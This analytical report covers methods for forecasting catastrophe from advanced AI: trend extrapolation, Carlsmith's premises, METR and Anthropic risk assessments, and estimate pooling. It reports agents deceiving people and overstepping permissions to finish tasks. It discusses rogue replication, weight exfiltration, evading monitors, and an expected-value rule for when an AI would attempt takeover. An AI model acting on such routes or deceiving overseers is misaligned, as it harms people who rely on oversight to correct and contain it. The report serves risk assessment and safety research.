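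For rogue replication, an analyst can also extrapolate results from tests of replication itself. In Palisade Research's experiment, the success rate at breaking into a machine and starting a working copy rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success. These grew almost eightfold, from about 1 to 16 to about 1 to 2, and another increase of that size would bring the success rate to nearly 80%. Two results are a weak basis for a trend, and this test too will saturate. But it measures several of the required tasks directly, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that skill at programming carries over to theft.

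An analyst can still use a saturated test to rule out late dates. Suppose testers are confident that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours but can't tell whether it is 20 or 200. If the requirement is 800 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, the latest date is 23 months away, but the earliest could be only eight months away. The forecast should cover that whole range rather than use 16 hours as the best estimate, because 16 hours is only the longest horizon the test can measure.

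## Estimating the chance of catastrophe once the capability exists

Suppose the trend continues and AI reaches the running example's 200-hour requirement in March 2028. An AI that tried to replicate would then have a good chance of succeeding, but it might never try, or it might work only where it can't reach its own weights. If copies got out, people might still contain them before they caused serious harm.

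*Conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe given that AI has reached a stated level. An analyst can split it into four factors:

conditional risk = P(AI tries) × P(it has an opening) × P(it succeeds) × P(catastrophe follows)

Each factor assumes that the ones before it came true. The capability requirement mostly concerns the third.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI that makes and carries out plans, understands the world well enough to see how it could gain power, and beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or political strategy.

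Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column is a rough judgment added in this report.

| Premise | Probability | Does it depend on the AI's level? |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | It is the level |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | Somewhat, since abler AI is more useful |
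| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | Partly, since people find it harder to check abler AI |
| Some deployed AI seeks power in unintended ways and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Largely |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Very much, relative to the defenders |
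| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | Hardly, since this is mostly a question of values |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Without the first premise, Carlsmith's estimate is about 8%. This is the conditional risk, and someone who thinks today's AI already fits his description should use it instead of the 5%. The conditional risk would change a lot with the AI's level of capability. If a more capable AI raised the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 80%, the risk would double to 16%. If better training methods cut the probability of the third from 40% to 10%, the risk would fall from 8% to 2%.

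In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Expecting AI sooner can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about the first premise would have raised the estimate only to 8%. He must also have come to think AI would be more dangerous once it existed.

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave more than 77%, and Kokotajlo gave 65%. The philosopher David Wallace gave 2%, and another philosopher, David Thorstad, gave 0.00002%. The highest of these is nearly four million times the lowest. If each reviewer had given all six premises the same probability, Soares's would be about 96%, Carlsmith's 61% and Thorstad's 8%. Those are big disagreements, but people often disagree that much about a single question, and here six of them multiply.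 (Some critics reject multiplying premises altogether.)

### When an AI would try

An AI's inclination to act can depend on its ability. Suppose an AI plans rationally, and values a successful takeover at S, a failed attempt at F, and carrying on with its ordinary work at N. If its chance of success is p, it prefers to try when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

which is the same as

p > (N − F) / (S − F)

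If S is 100 and F is 0, an AI that values its ordinary work at 90 will try only if it is more than 90% sure of success, while one that values its ordinary work at 20 will try if it is more than 20% sure.

An AI whose goals never change may therefore start to act once it is skilled enough. The good behavior of a weaker model with the same goals is weak evidence of what the stronger one will do. Safeguards lower p, so they can prevent attempts as well as defeat them. An AI might also have strong objections to lying or stealing, which would protect people well if every route to power required one or the other. But a very capable AI has more routes to choose from and may find one it doesn't object to.

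This is a model of a careful planner, and real systems may act on impulse or because of a quirk in their training.

### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR looked for direct evidence on these factors by studying the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored its agents. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

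To study means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

To assess motive, METR drew on incidents from companies' reports and its own tests, and gave little weight to benchmarks of agents' inclinations or staged demonstrations. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish them or appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. This is only moderately reassuring, because an agent has little reason to seize power it can't keep.

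On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behavior but varied in quality. Its experiment inside Anthropic suggested that models would find it very hard to fool the monitors if they had to write out their reasoning.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

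METR openly described the exercise's weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and a company with alarming evidence would have had the most reason to do so. Companies could also redact private information. METR admitted that its dependence on good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. That exercise probably led to METR's November report on research acceleration at Anthropic, which doesn't update the March finding about robustness. METR proposes to study, at each company, whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. The first two questions correspond roughly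 to motive and opportunity, and the third helps show how long the answers to the first two will stay valid.

### What a benchmark leaves out

In November 2025, METR relied mainly on a projected time horizon to conclude that OpenAI's next models were very unlikely to manage rogue replication. The same kind of inference would have been misleading a few months later. Someone who knew only that agents could rebuild programs that take people weeks might have expected that they could run a robust rogue deployment, but the direct inquiry showed that they were bad at the stealth such a deployment would require. A benchmark also can't show which permissions a company gives its agents or whether anyone reads its alerts.

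But a direct inquiry describes the models and safeguards of a single month, and it provides no scale that an analyst can extrapolate. The two methods work best together. An analyst can use the inquiry to establish roughly how dangerous AI is at one level of capability, and a benchmark trend to estimate when AI will exceed that level.

### Checking a company's argument

AI companies also estimate conditional risk for their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, is a good example of how to check such an argument. For each main claim, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed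 with it, so it could accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research because it couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the model couldn't automate those either and that the risk was very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so the first step relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was zero.

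Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR objected to counting this person as a no. It also thought the wording might lower people's answers, since Anthropic mentioned in the survey that it would use the results to rule the threshold in or out, and in one table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Because of its own trials, METR already doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

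METR also found gaps in the later steps. Anthropic hadn't argued explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. And an AI could speed up progress enormously without automating everything, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. A company deciding whether to use a new model internally doesn't yet have evidence from public use, so the quality of its own argument matters most at that stage.

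METR recommended letting employees answer with any percentage, surveying more of them in neutral language, and tracking earlier signs of acceleration such as improvements in algorithms. Reviewers also need good access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to assess Anthropic's August argument from its internal report alone, and the company could have vetoed publication.

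### Why safeguards and inclination differ by scenario

The same model can be safe from different scenarios for different reasons. In its February report, Anthropic rated how much protection it got from the model's lack of inclination and how much from monitoring and related safeguards. These are three of its eight scenarios:

| Scenario | Lack of inclination | Monitoring and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
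| Deliberately doing safety research badly, many times | Strong | Weak |
| Copying its own weights out and operating alone | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running a lasting rogue deployment inside the company | Moderate | Weak |

If Anthropic were wrong about the model's inclination, it would have little protection against bad safety research. It would be better protected against the second scenario, which is closest to the running example, because it also expected to detect an escape and thought the stakes were limited.

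Capability affects both columns indirectly. Anthropic trusted its fairly simple monitoring, and its tests that had found no dangerous goals, partly because it thought Opus 4.6 wasn't good enough to evade them. A model that learned to conceal its intentions would weaken both kinds of evidence at once, so a small gain in that one ability could sharply raise the conditional risk.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* relies on a similar assumption. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. It also calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but claims only that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The report's low estimate of overall risk therefore depends heavily on its judgment about inclination, the hardest factor to test.

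### How the risk changes with the level

We now stipulate values for the four factors in the running example. The figures cover one year at each capability level, measured by the 80% time horizon on METR's tests. The AI has an opening if it works where it can access its own weights.

| Level and safeguards | Tries | Has an opening | Succeeds | Catastrophe follows | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
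| 50 hours, 2026 safeguards | 40% | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 200 hours, 2026 safeguards | 40% | 50% | 64% | 5% | 0.64% |
| 2,000 hours, 2026 safeguards | 40% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 5.8% |
| 2,000 hours, better safeguards | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |

The 64% is the example's earlier estimate for an AI that just meets the requirement. If safeguards stay the same, risk rises steeply with capability, partly because people give a more capable AI more access and partly because its copies can do more after they escape. With better training, tighter permissions and faster containment, the most capable AI in the table is less dangerous than the one that just meets the requirement. These safeguards exceed the ordinary security the example assumes, so an analyst could instead account for some of them by raising the requirement, but doing both would count them twice.

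Suppose a forecaster asks for the risk "given advanced AI", and an analyst considers the last three rows equally likely. The average is about 2.2%, which is more than three times the risk in one of these situations, more than 20 times the risk in another, and well under half the risk in the third. The average also doesn't show how much the risk depends on what people do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological weapons found a similar rise and fall. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% without more capable models, 1.5% with them, and 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted a set of safeguards. These figures cover misuse, in which a person intends the harm. Published estimates of misalignment risk at each capability level are mostly in words rather than numbers.

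Anthropic's ratings are the closest thing to a series of estimates over time. In February 2026 it called the risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions "very low but not negligible". Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from the stronger Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and had improved its monitoring, but the model was better at getting around restrictions and people used it with less supervision. By August the rating for misalignment had risen to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary.

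So in Anthropic's judgment, the risk rose with capability even though some safeguards improved. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 1% to 5%. According to the same summary, the company had also raised its rating for some chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. A risk estimate can therefore be wrong because of a flaw in the safeguards, even if testers measured the model's abilities correctly.

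Estimates from outside the companies are much higher but concern more capable AI. Carlsmith's conditional risk of 8% is for AI that may exist for decades before 2070. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that AI taking over its own improvement within about a year would probably kill everyone. Anthropic's ratings cover a milder harm, since an action counts if it makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for instance by half. The three estimates could therefore be compatible if risk is very low for the models of early 2026, moderate for Carlsmith's AI and very high for AI that improves itself faster than people can respond. But someone who doubts that AI will be hard to align would put all three much lower.

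How quickly AI moves from one level to the next also matters. In the running example, going from 200 to 2,000 hours takes 3.3 doublings. Suppose people start building the better safeguards when AI reaches 200 hours and need 18 months to finish. If horizons double every seven months, the safeguards are ready about five months before AI reaches 2,000 hours. If horizons double every four months, AI reaches 2,000 hours about five months before the safeguards are ready, and the most dangerous row of the table applies during that gap.

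## Combining risk and timing into a dated forecast

If AI reaches a dangerous level of capability in 2027, there are four more years in which a catastrophe could happen before the end of 2031. If it gets there in late 2031, there are only a few weeks. Multiplying the conditional risk by the chance of arrival before the deadline therefore gives the right answer only in special cases. In general, the analyst has to work out the risk for each possible arrival year and add up the results:

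P(catastrophe by T) = Σ P(arrival in year t) × P(catastrophe between arrival and T, given arrival in year t)

The sum covers every year t up to the deadline T. "Arrival" means AI meets the capability requirement, so the formula assumes this kind of catastrophe can't happen earlier. If the requirement is too high, the forecast leaves out some dangerous years.

Suppose the chances of arrival in each year from 2027 to 2031 are 20%, 15%, 15%, 10% and 10%, which leaves a 30% chance of arrival after 2031 or never. These chances and the risks paired with them below are hypothetical.

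### One-off risk and yearly risk

In some scenarios, whether a catastrophe happens is decided soon after sufficiently capable AI arrives. For example, it may depend on whether the first such system has bad goals and a chance to act on them. An analyst can then use a one-off risk. If that risk is 8%, about what Carlsmith's premises imply once such AI exists, multiplying it by the 70% chance of arrival gives a forecast of 5.6% for the end of 2031.

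In other scenarios the danger continues, because many systems get new openings every year. Rogue replication is like this. The analyst then needs a *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe in a year given that it hasn't happened yet. With a hazard of 2% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If the hazard starts the year after arrival, AI that arrives in 2027 brings four years of risk by the end of 2031, which total 7.8%. Arrival in 2030 brings one year of risk, and arrival in 2031 brings none. Weighting the risk for each arrival year by the chance of arrival in that year gives an overall risk of 3.2% by the end of 2031.

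The two assumptions give nearly the same result for arrival in 2027 and differ more for each later year. With a distant deadline, the hazard gives the larger number, because the one-off risk never exceeds 8% while 2% a year compounds to 18% after ten years and 64% after fifty. A forecaster who gives a conditional risk without a period could mean either a one-off risk or a yearly hazard.

A constant annual hazard is hard to defend over fifty years, partly because the analyst doesn't know its value. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero or 4%. The average is 2%, but the fifty-year risk is 44%, compared with 64% if the hazard were known to be 2%, because each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the hazard is zero.

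### When the risk depends on the arrival date

Now suppose that AI is certain to reach the level eventually, and that the one-off risk is 12% if it arrives by the end of 2029 but only 4% if it arrives later, because people have had longer to prepare. Half of the arrival probability falls in each period, so the average risk is still 8%. Multiplying that by the 70% chance of arrival by 2031 gives 5.6% again, but the right answer is

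50% × 12% + 20% × 4% = 6.8%

The average is wrong because all the dangerous early arrivals come before the deadline, while most of the safer late ones come after it. The table shows what each arrival year adds to the three forecasts.

| Arrival year | Chance of arrival | One-off 8% | 2% a year | 12% early, 4% late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 2028 | 15% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
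| 2029 | 15% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 2030 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 2031 | 10% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Total | 70% | 5.6% | 3.2% | 6.8% |

An analyst should therefore ask a panel how likely a catastrophe is if AI reaches this level in 2027, in 2029, or in 2035. Later arrival might be more dangerous if there is far more computing power for copies of the AI to run on by then. But many people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expect delay to help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing AI progress so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up.

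The same calculation gives a final probability for the running example. The stipulated yearly risk was 0.64% for AI with an 80% horizon of 200 hours and 5.8% at 2,000 hours, both with 2026 safeguards, and 0.1% at 2,000 hours with better safeguards. Suppose the arrival chances above are for the 200-hour level, AI reaches 2,000 hours about a year later, and the risk starts the year after arrival. The median arrival date is later than the trend's date of March 2028 because progress may slow or the estimated capability requirement may be too low.

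If nobody improves the safeguards, the probability of catastrophe by the end of 2031 is 6.2%. If better safeguards cut the yearly risk to 0.1% from the start of 2030, the probability falls to 1.5%. Almost nine tenths of that 1.5% comes from the one-in-five chance that AI arrives in 2027, because that is the only case in which it spends a year at the higher level before the safeguards are ready.

### Pooling estimates that disagree

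When several people supply the numbers, the analyst should multiply each person's arrival probabilities by that person's risk estimates before averaging across people, as SaferAI did with its ransomware panel. Otherwise the forecast may not reflect that the people who expect AI soon are also the ones who think it dangerous.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, shows how much the method of pooling estimates can matter. It is based on a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They were asked to assume that human-level AI had been invented and to answer questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI.

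The essay then used a method that three other researchers had applied to the question of why we see no aliens. A simulation picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of these synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and their geometric mean was 1.6%. One low answer can make the product small, and no high answer can offset it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

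The 1.6% comes from converting each forecast to odds, taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converting back to a probability. Readers objected that the expected risk is the arithmetic mean, which was 9.65% for the same simulations. They were right, as the essay's own results show. In about 5% of the simulations, the risk was 50% or more. If each simulation is a world we might be living in, those worlds alone contribute at least 5% × 50% = 2.5% to the expected risk, which is more than 1.6%.

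If a coin toss sets the risk of catastrophe at 1% for heads and 50% for tails, about a quarter of tosses will end in catastrophe, which matches the arithmetic mean of the two risks. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone who accepted bets on catastrophe at those odds would lose money over many tosses.

Geometric pooling is more reasonable when several people with similar information estimate the same number and the analyst treats their answers as noisy estimates of it. If three of them say 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%, and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 3.7%. The lower figure may well be the better guess at what the group's evidence supports. A sensible compromise is to pool people's answers to a single question geometrically and use arithmetic means for every later step, where the spread represents the analyst's own uncertainty.

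The essay also acknowledges that the method fails if the answers are correlated. Someone who thinks AI is hard to align may also think it is hard to contain. But the simulation combines one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment, so many of the synthetic forecasts describe a view that nobody holds.

The essay puts more weight on the spread than on the 1.6%, and argues that funders should prepare separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and spend more on finding out which one we live in. That is good advice if the spread reflects facts that research could uncover, but in this survey it reflects disagreement between people, who may all be wrong in the same direction. Still, the survey suggests studying whether misaligned AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone, since that question accounted for most of the gap between experts and other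 respondents. The average answer was 57% overall and 76% among the experts.

### Models that keep the pieces connected

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modeling program Analytica. Users set their own probability for each premise with a slider and can compare the result with those of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose median estimate was 9.15%. The model fits a distribution to the reviewers' estimates, in which about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% above 27%. Users can also give weight to *outside views*, such as analogies with past technologies, that don't depend on Carlsmith's premises.

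The model's builders hope that it will make arguments about AI less polarized. They cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off California, in which 20 of 22 organizations agreed on a plan after working through a shared model. But people in that dispute could survey the platforms and the fish, and forecasters of an AI catastrophe have nothing comparable to survey. The model is also hard to use for dated forecasts, because users choose a time frame, such as "by 2070", but nothing in the calculation depends on it. To get a forecast for 2031, they have to come up with a new set of probabilities, and the model doesn't check whether those conflict with the set for 2070.

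A *Bayesian network* can represent the links between timing and risk. It consists of a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Suppose the pace of AI progress affects both the arrival date and the safeguards, and fast and slow progress are equally likely. The figures are again assumed.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
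|---|---|---|
| Arrival by the end of 2031 | 90% | 50% |
| Good safeguards at arrival | 20% | 60% |
| Risk given arrival (2% with good safeguards, 12% without) | 10% | 6% |
| Catastrophe by the end of 2031 | 9% | 3% |

The forecast is 6%. An analyst who ignored the common cause would multiply the average chance of arrival (70%) by the average risk (8%) and get 5.6%, which is only slightly too low. An analyst can also use the network to update the forecast. If it becomes clear next year that progress is fast, entering that fact raises the forecast to 9%, because it changes the estimates of both the arrival date and the safeguards. However, the tables grow quickly, and someone has to supply 32 probabilities for an effect with five yes-or-no causes.

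### Simulating cooperative and uncooperative AI labor

All these models require people to guess the conditional risk or its parts. *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026) instead simulates how danger could build up as AI does more of the work of developing AI. David Johnston led the project at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Work counts as cooperative if it helps people oversee and correct later systems, and as uncooperative if it makes later systems harder to oversee. Each kind of work tends to lead to more of the same kind. In the central case, 5% of AI's work is uncooperative at the start.

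New uncooperative work has two sources. People and cooperative AI produce some by accident, which EleutherAI calls *leakage*, and existing uncooperative work reproduces itself. Developers catch and fix part of both. In simplified form,

new uncooperative work = (1 − f) × (leakage + k × existing uncooperative work)

Here f is the share of misbehavior that developers have learned to fix, initially 28%, and k is how well uncooperative work propagates compared with cooperative work. EleutherAI sets k at 1, meaning that both propagate equally well, and sets leakage at 6.2% of the work that people and cooperative AI do.

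At first people do most of the work, so self-propagation adds little. It matters more as AI takes over more of the work, because uncooperative work then plays a larger part in shaping the next generation. If f stays at 28%, the equations give a long-run uncooperative share of about 16%. But uncooperative AI also works on evading detection, which lowers f to about 19% and raises the long-run share to about 25%. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk.

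That result is very sensitive to the inputs. The companion post *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* gives the figure in the last row.

| Change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage | About 10% |
| Uncooperative work propagates over 30% less well | Under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Under 10% |
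| Fixing known problems six times as fast | Under 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehavior propagates itself | About 1.5% |
| Uncooperative work propagates 3 to 4% better | Full takeover |

Nobody has measured how well uncooperative work propagates, and hardly any of today's misbehavior propagates at all. An error of a few percent in that number is enough to change the model's outcome from a bad equilibrium to a takeover. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions.

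EleutherAI also ran the simulation with many combinations of inputs, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of them. The other 65% is a poor estimate of the conditional risk in the formula, because the combinations come from rough ranges, the 10% line is somewhat arbitrary, and a large uncooperative share is not yet a catastrophe. The runs are more useful for judging evidence. When AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, the chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60% if developers observe no more misbehavior than today, and falls to 29% if they observe more.

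The simulation has no dates because it measures time by the growth of AI labor. If that labor doubles every five months, AI overtakes people after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after that. Faster growth takes AI through the same stages in less time, but in this model the risk at each stage doesn't depend on how soon AI reaches it.

That assumption is questionable. EleutherAI estimated how fast developers fix problems from audits in which known kinds of misbehavior halved about every four months. If developers kept to that pace while AI labor began doubling every three months instead of five, they would fix problems 40% more slowly relative to AI's growth. In the simulation, a fix rate below the central estimate leads to full takeover. So if fixing problems proceeds at human speed, an early, fast arrival is much more dangerous than a late, slow one.

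### What a delay is worth

A forecast that separates timing from risk can help evaluate a policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk from building AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejected the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day version and also delay training its next model by six weeks.

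The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The distributions around these medians are wide.

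Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

The combination formula can turn such delays into changes in risk. In the stipulated case, the risk is 12% for arrival by 2029 and 4% afterwards. If every arrival date moves 126 days later while preparations continue at the same pace, the forecast for the end of 2031 falls from 6.8% to 6.2%. The eventual risk also falls, from 8% to 7.6%, because some arrivals move into the safer period. If the risk were 8% whatever the date, the same delay would lower the 2031 forecast from 5.6% to 5.3% but leave the eventual risk unchanged, because it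 would only move some catastrophes past the end of 2031.

The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly the conditional risk falls with time, which the two sides disagree about. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. A forecaster who gives only one conditional risk, with no arrival dates, can't say what either plan would achieve.

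By the same arithmetic, a three-day delay lowers the 6.8% forecast by about 0.01 percentage points. But Anthropic said it would use the six weeks to improve security and alignment, and the estimate of two to three days doesn't count the effect of that work. If the work cut the risk for arrival by 2029 from 12% to 11.9%, the forecast would fall by 0.05 points, about four times as much as from the delay.

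## Finding steps counted twice or left out

A dated forecast ends in a single number, so mistakes in how its parts fit together are hard to see. After finishing a forecast, an analyst should check its parts for steps that depend on one another, obstacles counted twice, missing steps and distorted measurements.

### Steps that share a cause

If a plan has five unrelated steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the whole plan has a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Now suppose that all five depend on whether the developer is careless. A careless developer gives the AI a 90% chance at every step and a careful one gives it 30%, and the analyst thinks the two kinds equally likely. Each step still has a 60% chance on average, but the plan's chance is

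0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%

The answer is almost four times as high because each step that succeeds is evidence that the developer is careless, which makes the next step more likely. The chances of the five steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. If an analyst's later probabilities don't rise in this way, the analyst may have estimated each step without assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The analyst can fix this by estimating the whole chain once for a careless developer and once for a careful one, then averaging the two products.

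A shared cause can also lower a forecast. When two alternative routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Some causes raise the probability of one step and lower that of another. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in is evidence that AIs will try to escape, but it may also lead companies to guard them better.

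### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that multiplying a long list of probabilities nearly always gives too low an answer. The main example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican nominee, gave him a 50% chance at each, and concluded that he had a 2% chance overall. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

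Yudkowsky finds three faults in such estimates. People don't revise their view of the world enough when they imagine that the early stages have happened. They forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage or skip it. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so a skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

Nate Soares applied this criticism to Joseph Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own answers to a three-step version of the argument multiplied to 77%, but his quick answers to the six-step version multiplied to 69%, although his opinion of AI hadn't changed.

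Any forecaster can repeat this test by merging or splitting the steps and estimating them again. If the answer changes a lot, some of the conditional probabilities are wrong. Carlsmith's estimate passes, since his own three-step version also gives about 5%, though he may have had the first answer in mind when he made the second estimate.

A harder test is to write the opposite outcome as a chain too. If the probabilities of catastrophe and survival from the two chains don't add up to about 100%, at least one chain has a missing route or a badly estimated step. Soares suggested that survival might require three conditions, which were at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. At 50%, 75% and 60%, these give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without meeting all three, and critics make the same objection to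 chains leading to catastrophe. The same multiplication applies when companies argue that their models are safe. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in a safety case requires extremely high confidence in every claim it rests on. Ten independent claims at 95% each give only about 60% confidence in the conclusion.

Carlsmith's broader reply was that some claims do require many things to happen. Anyone who predicts that you will win the lottery, be struck by lightning and be attacked by a shark should multiply the probabilities. He argued that the premises should follow the argument's real uncertainties, and that any cause shared by several steps should be its own premise. In Silver's case that premise would be that Trump was a very effective campaigner, with some probability left over for his winning without being one. Carlsmith also said he was considering a higher probability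 for his fifth premise, because AI is more likely to disempower everyone in a world where it does a trillion dollars of damage.

The dispute came up again in 2023, over a forecast of a 0.4% chance that AI able to do nearly all human work cheaply would arrive by 2043. The forecasters multiplied ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and argued that a result above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities. The geometric mean of their probabilities was about 58%, and a 10% result requires about 79%. But 79% isn't unreasonable for a late step once the hardest early steps have succeeded.

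The first five steps were technical and had a combined probability of about 1%. The rest covered wars and other events that might derail progress, with a 62% chance that at least one would. One critic objected that if the technical steps succeeded by 2043, they would probably succeed only just before then, leaving little time for a derailment afterwards. The forecasters answered that a derailment happens earlier and prevents the technical steps from succeeding. That is consistent only if their technical probabilities assume a world without derailments. Otherwise the forecast counts a war that stops chip production twice, once in the probability for chip production and again in the probability of war.

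Removing the derailments would raise the forecast only from 0.4% to about 1%, so most of the disagreement must be about the technical steps. The forecasters said they had allowed for links between those steps, and that without the earlier steps they would have put chip production far below 46%. Another critic thought they hadn't allowed for them enough, because AI that automates research would also speed up the automation of physical work. This objection is a good one, and it applies to the steps where the forecast is most pessimistic.

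In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky called his estimate of the chance of being frozen and later revived an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman said he had estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had gone well, though he conceded that nobody can fully imagine having been surprised several times in a row. He argued that listing the steps forces people to think them through. He added that businesses routinely predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage, and do much better than by guessing the total.

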